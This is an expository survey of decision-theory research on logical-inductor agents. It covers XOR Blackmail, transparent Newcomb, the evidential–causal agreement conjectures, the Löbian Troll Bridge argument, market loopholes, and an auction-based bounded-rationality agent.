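A reader named tetraspace grouping asked Demski whether LICDT pays because of the Law of Logical Causality. Once a letter has arrived, learning that there was a disaster takes the agent's probability of paying to 0, and learning that there wasn't takes it to 1. The law would then class the disaster as an effect of the decision. Demski's reply included a correction to the post. Some time after writing the post, Demski had realised that both agents can keep their money, but "for an absolutely terrible reason".

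The correction assumes that disasters are much rarer than exploration, and that the agent explores by a form of the chicken rule: if it is more than 1 − ε sure of what it will do, it does something else. Let r be the share of rounds on which the agent would pay if it received a letter, and d the share with a disaster. Letters that the agent pays arrive at the rate r(1 − d), and letters that it refuses arrive at the rate (1 − r)d. By Bayes' rule, an agent with accurate beliefs who has just received a letter expects to pay with probability

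r(1 − d) / [r(1 − d) + (1 − r)d].

The chicken rule keeps this probability from settling above 1 − ε, which means that

r/(1 − r) ≤ ((1 − ε)/ε) · (d/(1 − d)).

For ε = 0.01 and d = 0.0001, r is at most about 1%. If the agent were willing to pay more often than that, it would pay in response to nearly every letter it received. It would learn this, become too sure that it was about to pay, and refuse. So on about 99% of rounds, the researcher predicts that the agent would refuse and sends nothing unless there is a disaster.

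At this limit the agent loses about 0.01 a round, compared with 1.0001 if it always paid and 0.0002 if it never paid. But it refuses because it is so confident that it will pay, and it still pays in response to about 99% of the letters it receives. The protection also depends on the disaster being rare. With the post's disaster rate of 0.01 and the same ε, the bound allows the agent to be willing to pay on half of all rounds.

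The correction doesn't refute the original theorem, which uses a different exploration rule, based on the sentence Sₙ, and covers only the rounds on which the agent isn't exploring. But Demski remarks that other ways of exploring do only a little better against perfect predictors, and Sₙ seems to have a similar problem. If the agent pays whenever it isn't exploring, most letters reach it on such rounds, so a letter is evidence that it isn't exploring. That evidence lowers the price of Sₙ, and if the price falls below ε, Sₙ is true and the agent explores. A rough count for the same ε and d suggests that the agent would be willing to pay on about 2% of rounds. LICDT may therefore pay on every round the theorem covers, but those rounds may be few.

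### Transparent Newcomb

The same mechanism leads to a worse outcome in a version of Newcomb's problem where both boxes are transparent. The predictor fills the large box if it expects that the agent would take only that box after seeing it full. Yudkowsky and Soares show that textbook EDT and CDT agents both take both boxes here. Once an agent sees the million, its choice neither affects the box's contents nor gives new evidence about them, and taking both boxes yields $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000. The predictor foresees this and leaves the large box empty.

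An agent that explores by the chicken rule loses the prize even if it is inclined to one-box. Against a perfect predictor, it sees a full box only when it is going to one-box, so if it saw full boxes infinitely often, its confidence that it one-boxes on seeing a full box would approach certainty. But once that confidence reached 1 − ε, the rule would make it two-box, and the predictor would foresee this and leave the box empty. The agent therefore sees a full box only finitely many times and faces empty ones from then on. This is the earlier bound with d = 0, which forces r to be 0. In XOR Blackmail, occasional refusals keep the agent's confidence below the limit, but nothing comparable happens here.

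### Choosing before the letter arrives

*My Current Take on Counterfactuals* sorts the open problems of decision theory into three groups. Ordinary Newcomb and 5-and-10 are problems about counterfactuals, XOR Blackmail and transparent Newcomb are problems of "logical updatelessness", and games such as the prisoner's dilemma form the last group. A better theory of counterfactuals might not be enough for XOR Blackmail, because LICDT's conditional expectations of −1 and −2 are already accurate for an agent that has the letter. As in Alice's card game, the loss comes from updating before choosing. Before any letter comes, the choice is between policies worth −1.01 and −0.02. Demski thought updatelessness might cause serious trouble between agents, but considered it the best hope for the second group. Demski also left open how the post's own proposal, which is not updateless, would do on XOR Blackmail.

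Functional decision theory (FDT), proposed by Yudkowsky and Soares, reaches a similar result differently. An FDT agent considers what would follow if its decision procedure gave a different output when shown a letter. A different output would change whether the letter comes but not whether there are termites, so the agent refuses. In transparent Newcomb, a different output would change whether the box is full, so the agent one-boxes. This reasoning requires a model of everything that depends on the agent's procedure. Yudkowsky and Soares call learning such a model from observation perhaps FDT's largest open problem.

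Updateless agents also have less reason to rewrite themselves. If LICDT could bind itself to refuse before any letter came, it would gain 0.99 a round, so it has a motive to change its own decision rule. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, sketch proofs that certain updateless agents lack this motive. The paper treats two versions of updateless decision theory:

- UDT 1.1 chooses a whole policy at once, taking the policy π with the highest E(U | the agent's policy is π) under its prior beliefs.
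- UDT 1.0 chooses one response at a time, taking the action a with the highest E(U | the agent does a on observing o), again under its prior beliefs.

UDT 1.0 and UDT 1.1 can differ when an agent has to coordinate with itself. Suppose an agent chooses twice between a red and a green button, and its memory of the first choice is erased before the second. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. UDT 1.1 presses green. UDT 1.0 may press red if it expects to press red on the other occasion.

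The proof for UDT 1.1 needs only the fairness assumption that a policy's expected utility depends on its outward behaviour. For any policy that includes rewriting oneself, another policy then behaves identically without the rewriting, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying because an agent that decides everything in one calculation never has to trust a later self whose choices it can't predict.

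Their main theorem gives the same conclusion for UDT 1.0, which knows the rule its later selves will follow but need not know what they will do. The theorem requires stronger assumptions: a self-modification may change only one response, the agent must not expect coordination failures like the one with the buttons, and it must not underestimate how good its later choices will be. Demski and colleagues compare the last requirement to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it.

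These theorems don't cover logical inductors. An inductor's early prices can be almost anything, which makes them a poor prior, so an updateless agent built on one should use later information unless it has a reason not to. Demski and colleagues illustrate this with counterfactual mugging. A perfect predictor tosses a coin and asks the agent for $10 on heads. On tails, it pays the agent $100 if the agent would have paid on heads. Suppose the coin has an unknown bias and the agent first sees some practice tosses. If the predictor considers what the agent would have done after those same tosses, the agent should use them and pay only if the chance of heads is below 10/11. If the predictor averages over all the practice tosses the agent might have seen, the agent should ignore the ones it saw and pay.

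Nobody has yet shown how to make an inductor treat the results of its own thinking in this way. One obstacle is that a sentence listing all of an inductor's current prices is longer than any sentence it has priced so far. Sam Eisenstat's unpublished "Bayesian Logical Induction" adds constraints on beliefs about such long sentences. Demski and colleagues conjecture that these constraints, with further conditions, would allow UDT 1.0 to run on an inductor.

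## When the two agents agree, and the Troll Bridge exception

LIEDT and LICDT have so far behaved alike. Both take two boxes when the predictor shares their beliefs, and both pay the blackmailer. But Demski could prove this agreement only for a much simpler case, where the utility depends only on the action and no two actions have the same utility. Because the agents explore, the inductor eventually learns the utilities well enough to rank the actions correctly. From then on, both agents take the best action whenever they aren't exploring. The theorem excludes ties because the inductor's small remaining errors would break them, perhaps differently for each agent. The theorem covers the 5-and-10 problem but not Newcomb's problem, where the utility also depends on the prediction.

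### Fair problems

There is reason to expect much wider agreement. Suppose LIEDT has settled on one action. It takes the others only when it explores, so it judges them by the same rounds as LICDT would. The two agents can disagree only about the action LIEDT has settled on, and only if that action pays differently when the agent chooses it than when the agent explores. Demski regards such a difference as somewhat unfair, because the payoff then depends on the agent's reasons for acting, and an environment could use those reasons to punish any one decision theory. To exclude it, the post defines three classes of problem:

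- A problem is **fair** if agents with the same long-run action probabilities get the same long-run utility from each action, whether or not they are exploring. In symbols, suppose that Pₙ(Aₙ = a) has a limit for every action a, and that a second agent B has the same limits. Then Eₙ(Uₙ | Aₙ = a) and Eₙ(Uₙ | Aₙ = a ∧ Sₙ) must approach a common limit, which must be the same for B.
- A fair problem is **continuous** if these limiting utilities vary continuously with the limiting action probabilities.
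- A problem is **deterministically fair** if the utility on round n depends only on the action and on the probabilities that the agent's own inductor assigns to the actions.

Demski's version of Newcomb's problem meets all three definitions. Demski wasn't especially happy with the definitions, partly because they measure an agent's behaviour with the agent's own inductor.

Every continuous fair problem has an equilibrium, a set of action probabilities that is a best response to the utilities it produces. As with Nash equilibria in games, a fixed-point theorem guarantees this because the utilities change smoothly with the probabilities. In a version of Death in Damascus where going to a city gives a utility of 1 minus the agent's probability of going there, choosing each city half the time is an equilibrium, because both then give 0.5. If Death instead always waited in the city the agent was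 more likely to choose, and in Damascus when the two were equally likely, the utilities would jump at 0.5 and there would be no equilibrium.

Fairness makes the causal and evidential expectations equal in the limit, so LIEDT and LICDT have the same equilibria. If either agent converges, it converges to one of these equilibria, but the two agents needn't converge to the same one. For example, if the reward for each action equals the probability that the inductor assigns to it, always taking action 1 and always taking action 2 are both equilibria, and agents with different early beliefs could converge to different actions. An agent might also never converge, since in some games any small departure from the equilibrium gives the players a reason to move further away.

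Demski conjectured that, on problems that are both continuous and deterministically fair, any mixture of actions that either LICDT or LIEDT can converge to using some logical inductor, the other can also converge to using some logical inductor. The two inductors may differ, so a proof wouldn't show that the agents act alike when they share one. Demski thought the proof might not be hard, because these problems leave the agents so little room to act differently. No proof or refutation seems to have appeared.

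The nearest later result assumes much of what the conjecture is meant to explain. *Logical Inductors Converge to Correlated Equilibria (Kinda)* (2018) shows that inductors of similar strength, playing a game against each other repeatedly, converge to a correlated equilibrium, in which players may coordinate as if by a shared signal and none can gain by deviating alone. The proof assumes that, in the limit, conditioning on a player's own move doesn't change its probabilities for the others' moves. Under that assumption, causal and evidential best responses are already the same. A reader asked whether anyone had proved that the assumption holds in some non-trivial case, such as a game between identical players.

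### What happens when the environment reacts to exploration

Beyond these formal classes, Demski expected CDT and EDT to coincide under three conditions, all stated informally:

1. The agent's choices are ratifiable, as a logical inductor ensures.
2. The agent obeys the Law of Logical Causality, as LICDT does.
3. The environment doesn't react to whether the agent is exploring.

This post introduced the condition about exploration, which helps justify the law. If exploration makes an agent's actions independent of everything else, the agent can safely treat anything that still varies with its actions as an effect of them.

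A problem called Troll Bridge breaks this condition. In the version in *Musings on Exploration*, an agent can stay on its side of a bridge for a utility of 0.5 or cross for a utility of 1. A troll blows up the bridge exactly when the agent crosses to explore, which leaves the agent with 0. Suppose ε is 0.02, so the agent makes an exploratory crossing on 1% of rounds. LICDT considers only those crossings, so it expects a utility of 0 from crossing and stays.

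LIEDT's choice depends on its habits. If it already crosses by choice, it crosses safely on 98% of rounds and meets the troll on 1%, so it expects about 0.99 (0.98/0.99) from crossing and keeps crossing. If it stays by choice, it meets the troll every time it does cross, so it keeps staying. LIEDT prefers crossing once it crosses by choice on more than 1% of rounds. The habitual crosser averages 0.985 a round, compared with 0.495 for the habitual stayer. The causal agent does badly here because its experiments give misleading results, while the evidential agent may do well because it also learns from its ordinary choices.

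*Musings on Exploration* argues that this version is unfair to any agent that learns by experiment, since a similar troll can target most ways of exploring. The troll can strike when a learning algorithm tries an action at random, or when an algorithm that adds a bonus for informative actions gives a large one. A person who didn't know the rule might learn to avoid the bridge if the troll punished the thought of trying something unusual. The post suggests one exception, Thompson sampling, in which an agent draws a hypothesis at random according to its beliefs and takes the best action under that hypothesis. A reader pointed out that this is random too, and the post's author agreed that a troll could strike whenever crossing wasn't the agent's top-ranked action.

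The same post also argues against forced exploration on the grounds that a capable agent would remove it from its own code. Demski replied that an agent wouldn't do this if exploration was useful and the agent could see why. For the chicken rule in particular, removing the threat would leave the agent unable to reason about the actions it doesn't take.

### The Löbian argument

Demski agrees that a troll who only punishes experiments shows little, because an agent that starts out optimistic about the bridge can cross forever. Agents that reason logically face a more serious problem. It arises from Löb's theorem, which also produces the spurious counterfactual in the 5-and-10 problem. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) uses the theorem to design programs that cooperate after examining each other's source code. Löb's theorem says that if a formal system that includes Peano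 arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers, proves □φ → φ, where □φ means "the system proves φ", then it proves φ.

By Löb's theorem, a sound system can prove □φ → φ only if it also proves φ. This may be surprising, because □φ → φ means only that φ is true if it is provable, and that holds for every φ when the system is sound.

*Troll Bridge*, which Demski published in 2019, credits the results to Sam Eisenstat. The payoffs are now 10 for a safe crossing, 0 for staying and −10 for an explosion. The troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses for "a dumb reason", which here means that it is exploring or that its formal system is inconsistent. The agent is certain of anything it has proved. Let φ be the sentence "if I cross on this round, I get −10". The agent can reason as follows:

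1. Suppose there is a proof of φ, and suppose I cross anyway.
2. I would have known from the proof that crossing yields −10, and I know that staying yields 0. So I can't have crossed because it looked like the better choice.
3. Then I was exploring, or my formal system is inconsistent. The troll blows up the bridge in both cases, and I get −10.
4. So if there is a proof of φ, then φ is true.
5. By Löb's theorem, φ has a proof. Crossing yields −10, so I should stay.

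The argument holds however unlikely or mild the explosion is. Even if the explosion meant a loss of only 0.000001, the agent would still give up a likely gain of 10 to avoid it. Refusing to cross would be cautious if the agent seriously doubted its own consistency, but this agent is certain that crossing would lead to an explosion, whatever it believed before.

These steps describe an idealised agent that knows every logical consequence of its beliefs. Demski says that a logical-inductor agent also ends up not crossing, but omits the proof. Such an agent might cross successfully for a long time, collecting 10 on nearly every round, until it finds the Löbian proof and stops. If that is right, the two agents disagree only temporarily in the simple version. LIEDT eventually stops crossing, as LICDT does, and its earnings fall by about half.

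Troll Bridge began as a counterexample to a theory of counterfactuals based on proof length. In this theory, B counts as a consequence of A if the shortest proof of B from A is much shorter than the shortest proof of not-B from A. The theory suits agents with a chicken rule, because that rule makes it hard for an agent to prove which action it will take. The agent has to trace the whole execution of its own code to do that, so it finds shorter proofs about the effects of actions first. In Troll Bridge, however, the Löbian proof is also short, so the explosion counts as a consequence of crossing.

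An agent can't simply drop the chicken rule either, because that would bring back the spurious counterfactuals of the 5-and-10 problem, which arise much more often than trolls do.

### Is the reasoning wrong?

One reader thought the argument sounded sane, because an agent that acts only on proof would cross only if it had proved that crossing was safe, and hence that its own logic was consistent. Gödel showed that only an inconsistent system can prove its own consistency. Demski came to accept that this defence might work for an agent that needs proof before it acts. But an agent that uses probabilities could cross as a calculated risk, and its only reason for expecting an explosion is an argument that starts from that expectation.

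Demski compared the agent's reasoning to that of a chess player who sees a queen sacrifice that forces checkmate in four moves, but concludes that it must fail because only bad players put their queen in danger and a bad player would bungle the mate. In the discussion, Demski conceded that a careless-looking move can be real evidence of careless moves to come. The mistake is to call a move careless *only because* one would play badly after making it. Another reader argued, and Demski agreed, that someone who knows the agent's code and sees the agent step onto the bridge should expect an explosion, but that the agent shouldn't use that inference to decide whether to cross.

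### Does the argument apply to logical inductors?

The argument depends on step 2, in which a proof that crossing is bad makes the agent believe it. Whether this holds for a logical inductor depends on the details of its market. In *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, Demski (2017) had sketched a proof, without checking it in detail, for an agent that uses its inductor twice. The agent first runs the inductor for a short time f(n), such as log n steps, and uses the resulting beliefs to choose a policy for how to use the beliefs it has after n steps. Choosing a policy this early imitates updatelessness, so the agent can refuse the blackmailer and one-box in Agent Simulates Predictor, if f grows slowly enough. It doesn't help with Troll Bridge, because as long as f keeps growing, the early beliefs eventually reflect the Löbian proof.

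In a reply to that post, Paul Christiano doubted the argument and suggested testing it on a market where one trader starts with 90% of the money and trades to make the agent cross. Demski answered that if prices jump to 100% whenever a proof appears, a proof that crossing is bad would bankrupt this trader at once. Demski expected the same result for inductors whose prices take a little longer to reflect a proof, but granted that the delay might block the argument.

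*Passing Troll Bridge* (2018) examines Christiano's test and also concludes that an inductor whose prices jump to 100% probably ends up refusing to cross. It then describes a loophole that could cause the same problem for the standard inductor. The standard construction limits how much each trader can lose, but shares in a proved sentence can't lose money, so the limit doesn't restrict buying them. A small trader can wait for a proof and then buy an enormous number of shares, enough to outweigh any wealthy trader betting the other way. A proof that crossing is bad would therefore keep the agent from crossing, as the Löbian argument requires.

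The loophole also undermines Garrabrant's 5-and-10 example, in which a wealthy trader makes the agent take the 5 forever. If a proof that the 10 pays more appears in time, a small trader can use it to end the wealthy trader's control over the agent's choice. *Passing Troll Bridge* suggests that a suitable ordering of proofs could make any given inductor settle on either bill.

Demski then closes the loophole by capping the number of shares a trader can buy according to the trader's worst-case wealth. Some fast traders can exploit the resulting market, so it isn't strictly a logical inductor, but Demski argues that every theorem in *Logical Induction* still holds for it. One wealthy trader, the "enforcer", can now keep the agent crossing in the simple version of the problem. It buys shares in a successful crossing whenever they cost less than 51 cents, and spends its whole budget if necessary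 to keep the price above 50.5 cents. Staying is worth almost exactly 50 cents, so the agent crosses. The shares then nearly always pay a dollar, so the traders who sold them to the enforcer for at most 51 cents lose money on average.

The post's proof is unfinished because it doesn't show that the other traders almost never have a lucky streak long enough to match the enforcer's wealth. The author was "extremely confident" of this, by analogy with the theorem that a gambler who keeps playing a losing game eventually goes broke. The post also assumes that news of safe crossings reaches the market as promptly as news of explosions. With the cap in place, a proof that crossing is bad might fail to convince the agent. If so, step 2 fails and Löb's theorem no longer yields the proof.

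In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Demski found this escape interesting but "worryingly unprincipled". The agent crosses because its beliefs respond weakly to proof. Tying those beliefs more closely to logic would improve them by removing an opportunity for traders to take free money, but the agent would then make a worse decision.

### Separating counterfactuals from conditionals

In 2021, Demski proposed letting the agent's beliefs follow logic strictly but basing its choices on separate counterfactual expectations. By the Dutch book argument, the counterfactual and conditional expectations should be equal in real situations, but Demski suggested that they could still differ within hypothetical reasoning. Suppose an agent has counterfactual expectations of 10 for crossing and 0 for staying, and that there is again a proof that crossing yields −10. The agent's conditional expectation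 for crossing falls, but its counterfactual expectation stays at 10, so it crosses because crossing looks best. That isn't a dumb reason, so the bridge holds and the agent gets 10. Supposing that the proof exists therefore no longer implies that crossing yields −10, and Löb's theorem doesn't apply. Since no such proof exists, the conditional expectation also remains 10, and a bookmaker has no difference to exploit.

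The troll could respond by punishing any agent whose counterfactual and conditional expectations differ. Demski replied that this troll would blow up the bridge under everyone who doesn't reason like EDT, and that those who do reason like EDT never cross. Nobody could win, so failing to cross would no longer be a sign of bad reasoning.

The proposal has no mechanism for making the two expectations agree in practice. Setting the counterfactual value of crossing to 10 would work for this bridge but would leave the agent unable to learn about a dangerous one. Demski considered a new kind of conditional bet. It would be void if its condition failed, but its price wouldn't have to follow a proof that the condition implies the outcome. This would mean giving up the standard formula for conditional probability, even where the condition has a positive probability. Demski also conceded that an agent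 might still refuse to cross if the initial distribution of wealth among its traders was unlucky, so the proposal would make crossing permissible for a rational agent but wouldn't guarantee it.

### Exploration by auction

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) describes an agent that uses neither conditional probabilities nor forced random exploration. The agent considers a set of hypotheses, each of which recommends an action and predicts a reward between 0 and 1 on every round. The agent also estimates the reward it will get, and these estimates must not exceed its actual rewards on average in the long run. If a hypothesis keeps predicting a higher reward than the agent estimates, the agent may keep rejecting it only if, in tests, its predictions exceed the actual rewards by a total that grows without limit.

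An auction on each round can produce such an agent. The hypothesis with the highest bid chooses the action, pays the reward it promised and receives the actual reward. No hypothesis can bid more than its wealth, but each gets a small regular allowance. Each hypothesis's allowances add up to infinity over time, while the total allowance paid out per round shrinks towards zero. A discredited hypothesis can therefore save up enough to bid for another test, and these tests replace exploration rounds.

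Oesterheld and colleagues grant that artificial agents can nearly always randomise in practice, but don't want a theory of rationality to depend on it. They also object to the standard goal of minimising regret, the shortfall against the best available action, for agents that randomise. In their version of Newcomb's problem, an agent that one-boxes with probability p gets 1/4 + p/2 from one-boxing and p/4 more from two-boxing. Its regret is p²/4, so an agent that minimises regret always two-boxes and earns 0.25, the lowest possible expected payoff, when it could earn 0.75 by always one-boxing.

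A theorem about guaranteed payoffs implies that their own agents learn to one-box in Newcomb's problem. If an agent can easily identify an option that always pays at least L, it learns to earn at least L on average. The theorem doesn't settle Demski's version, where the payoff from one-boxing isn't guaranteed because it depends on how often the agent one-boxes.

The paper doesn't discuss Troll Bridge, but its definitions imply an answer for the simple version. Suppose a hypothesis recommends crossing and promises a reward of 0.9. If the bridge holds whenever the auction leads the agent to test this hypothesis, its promises never exceed the rewards, so the agent can reject it only finitely often and must eventually average at least 0.9. The Löbian argument that crossing is bad can't change this, because the agent judges hypotheses by their results. But if the troll can recognise the tests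 and blows up the bridge each time, the hypothesis builds up a bad record and the agent may reject it forever.
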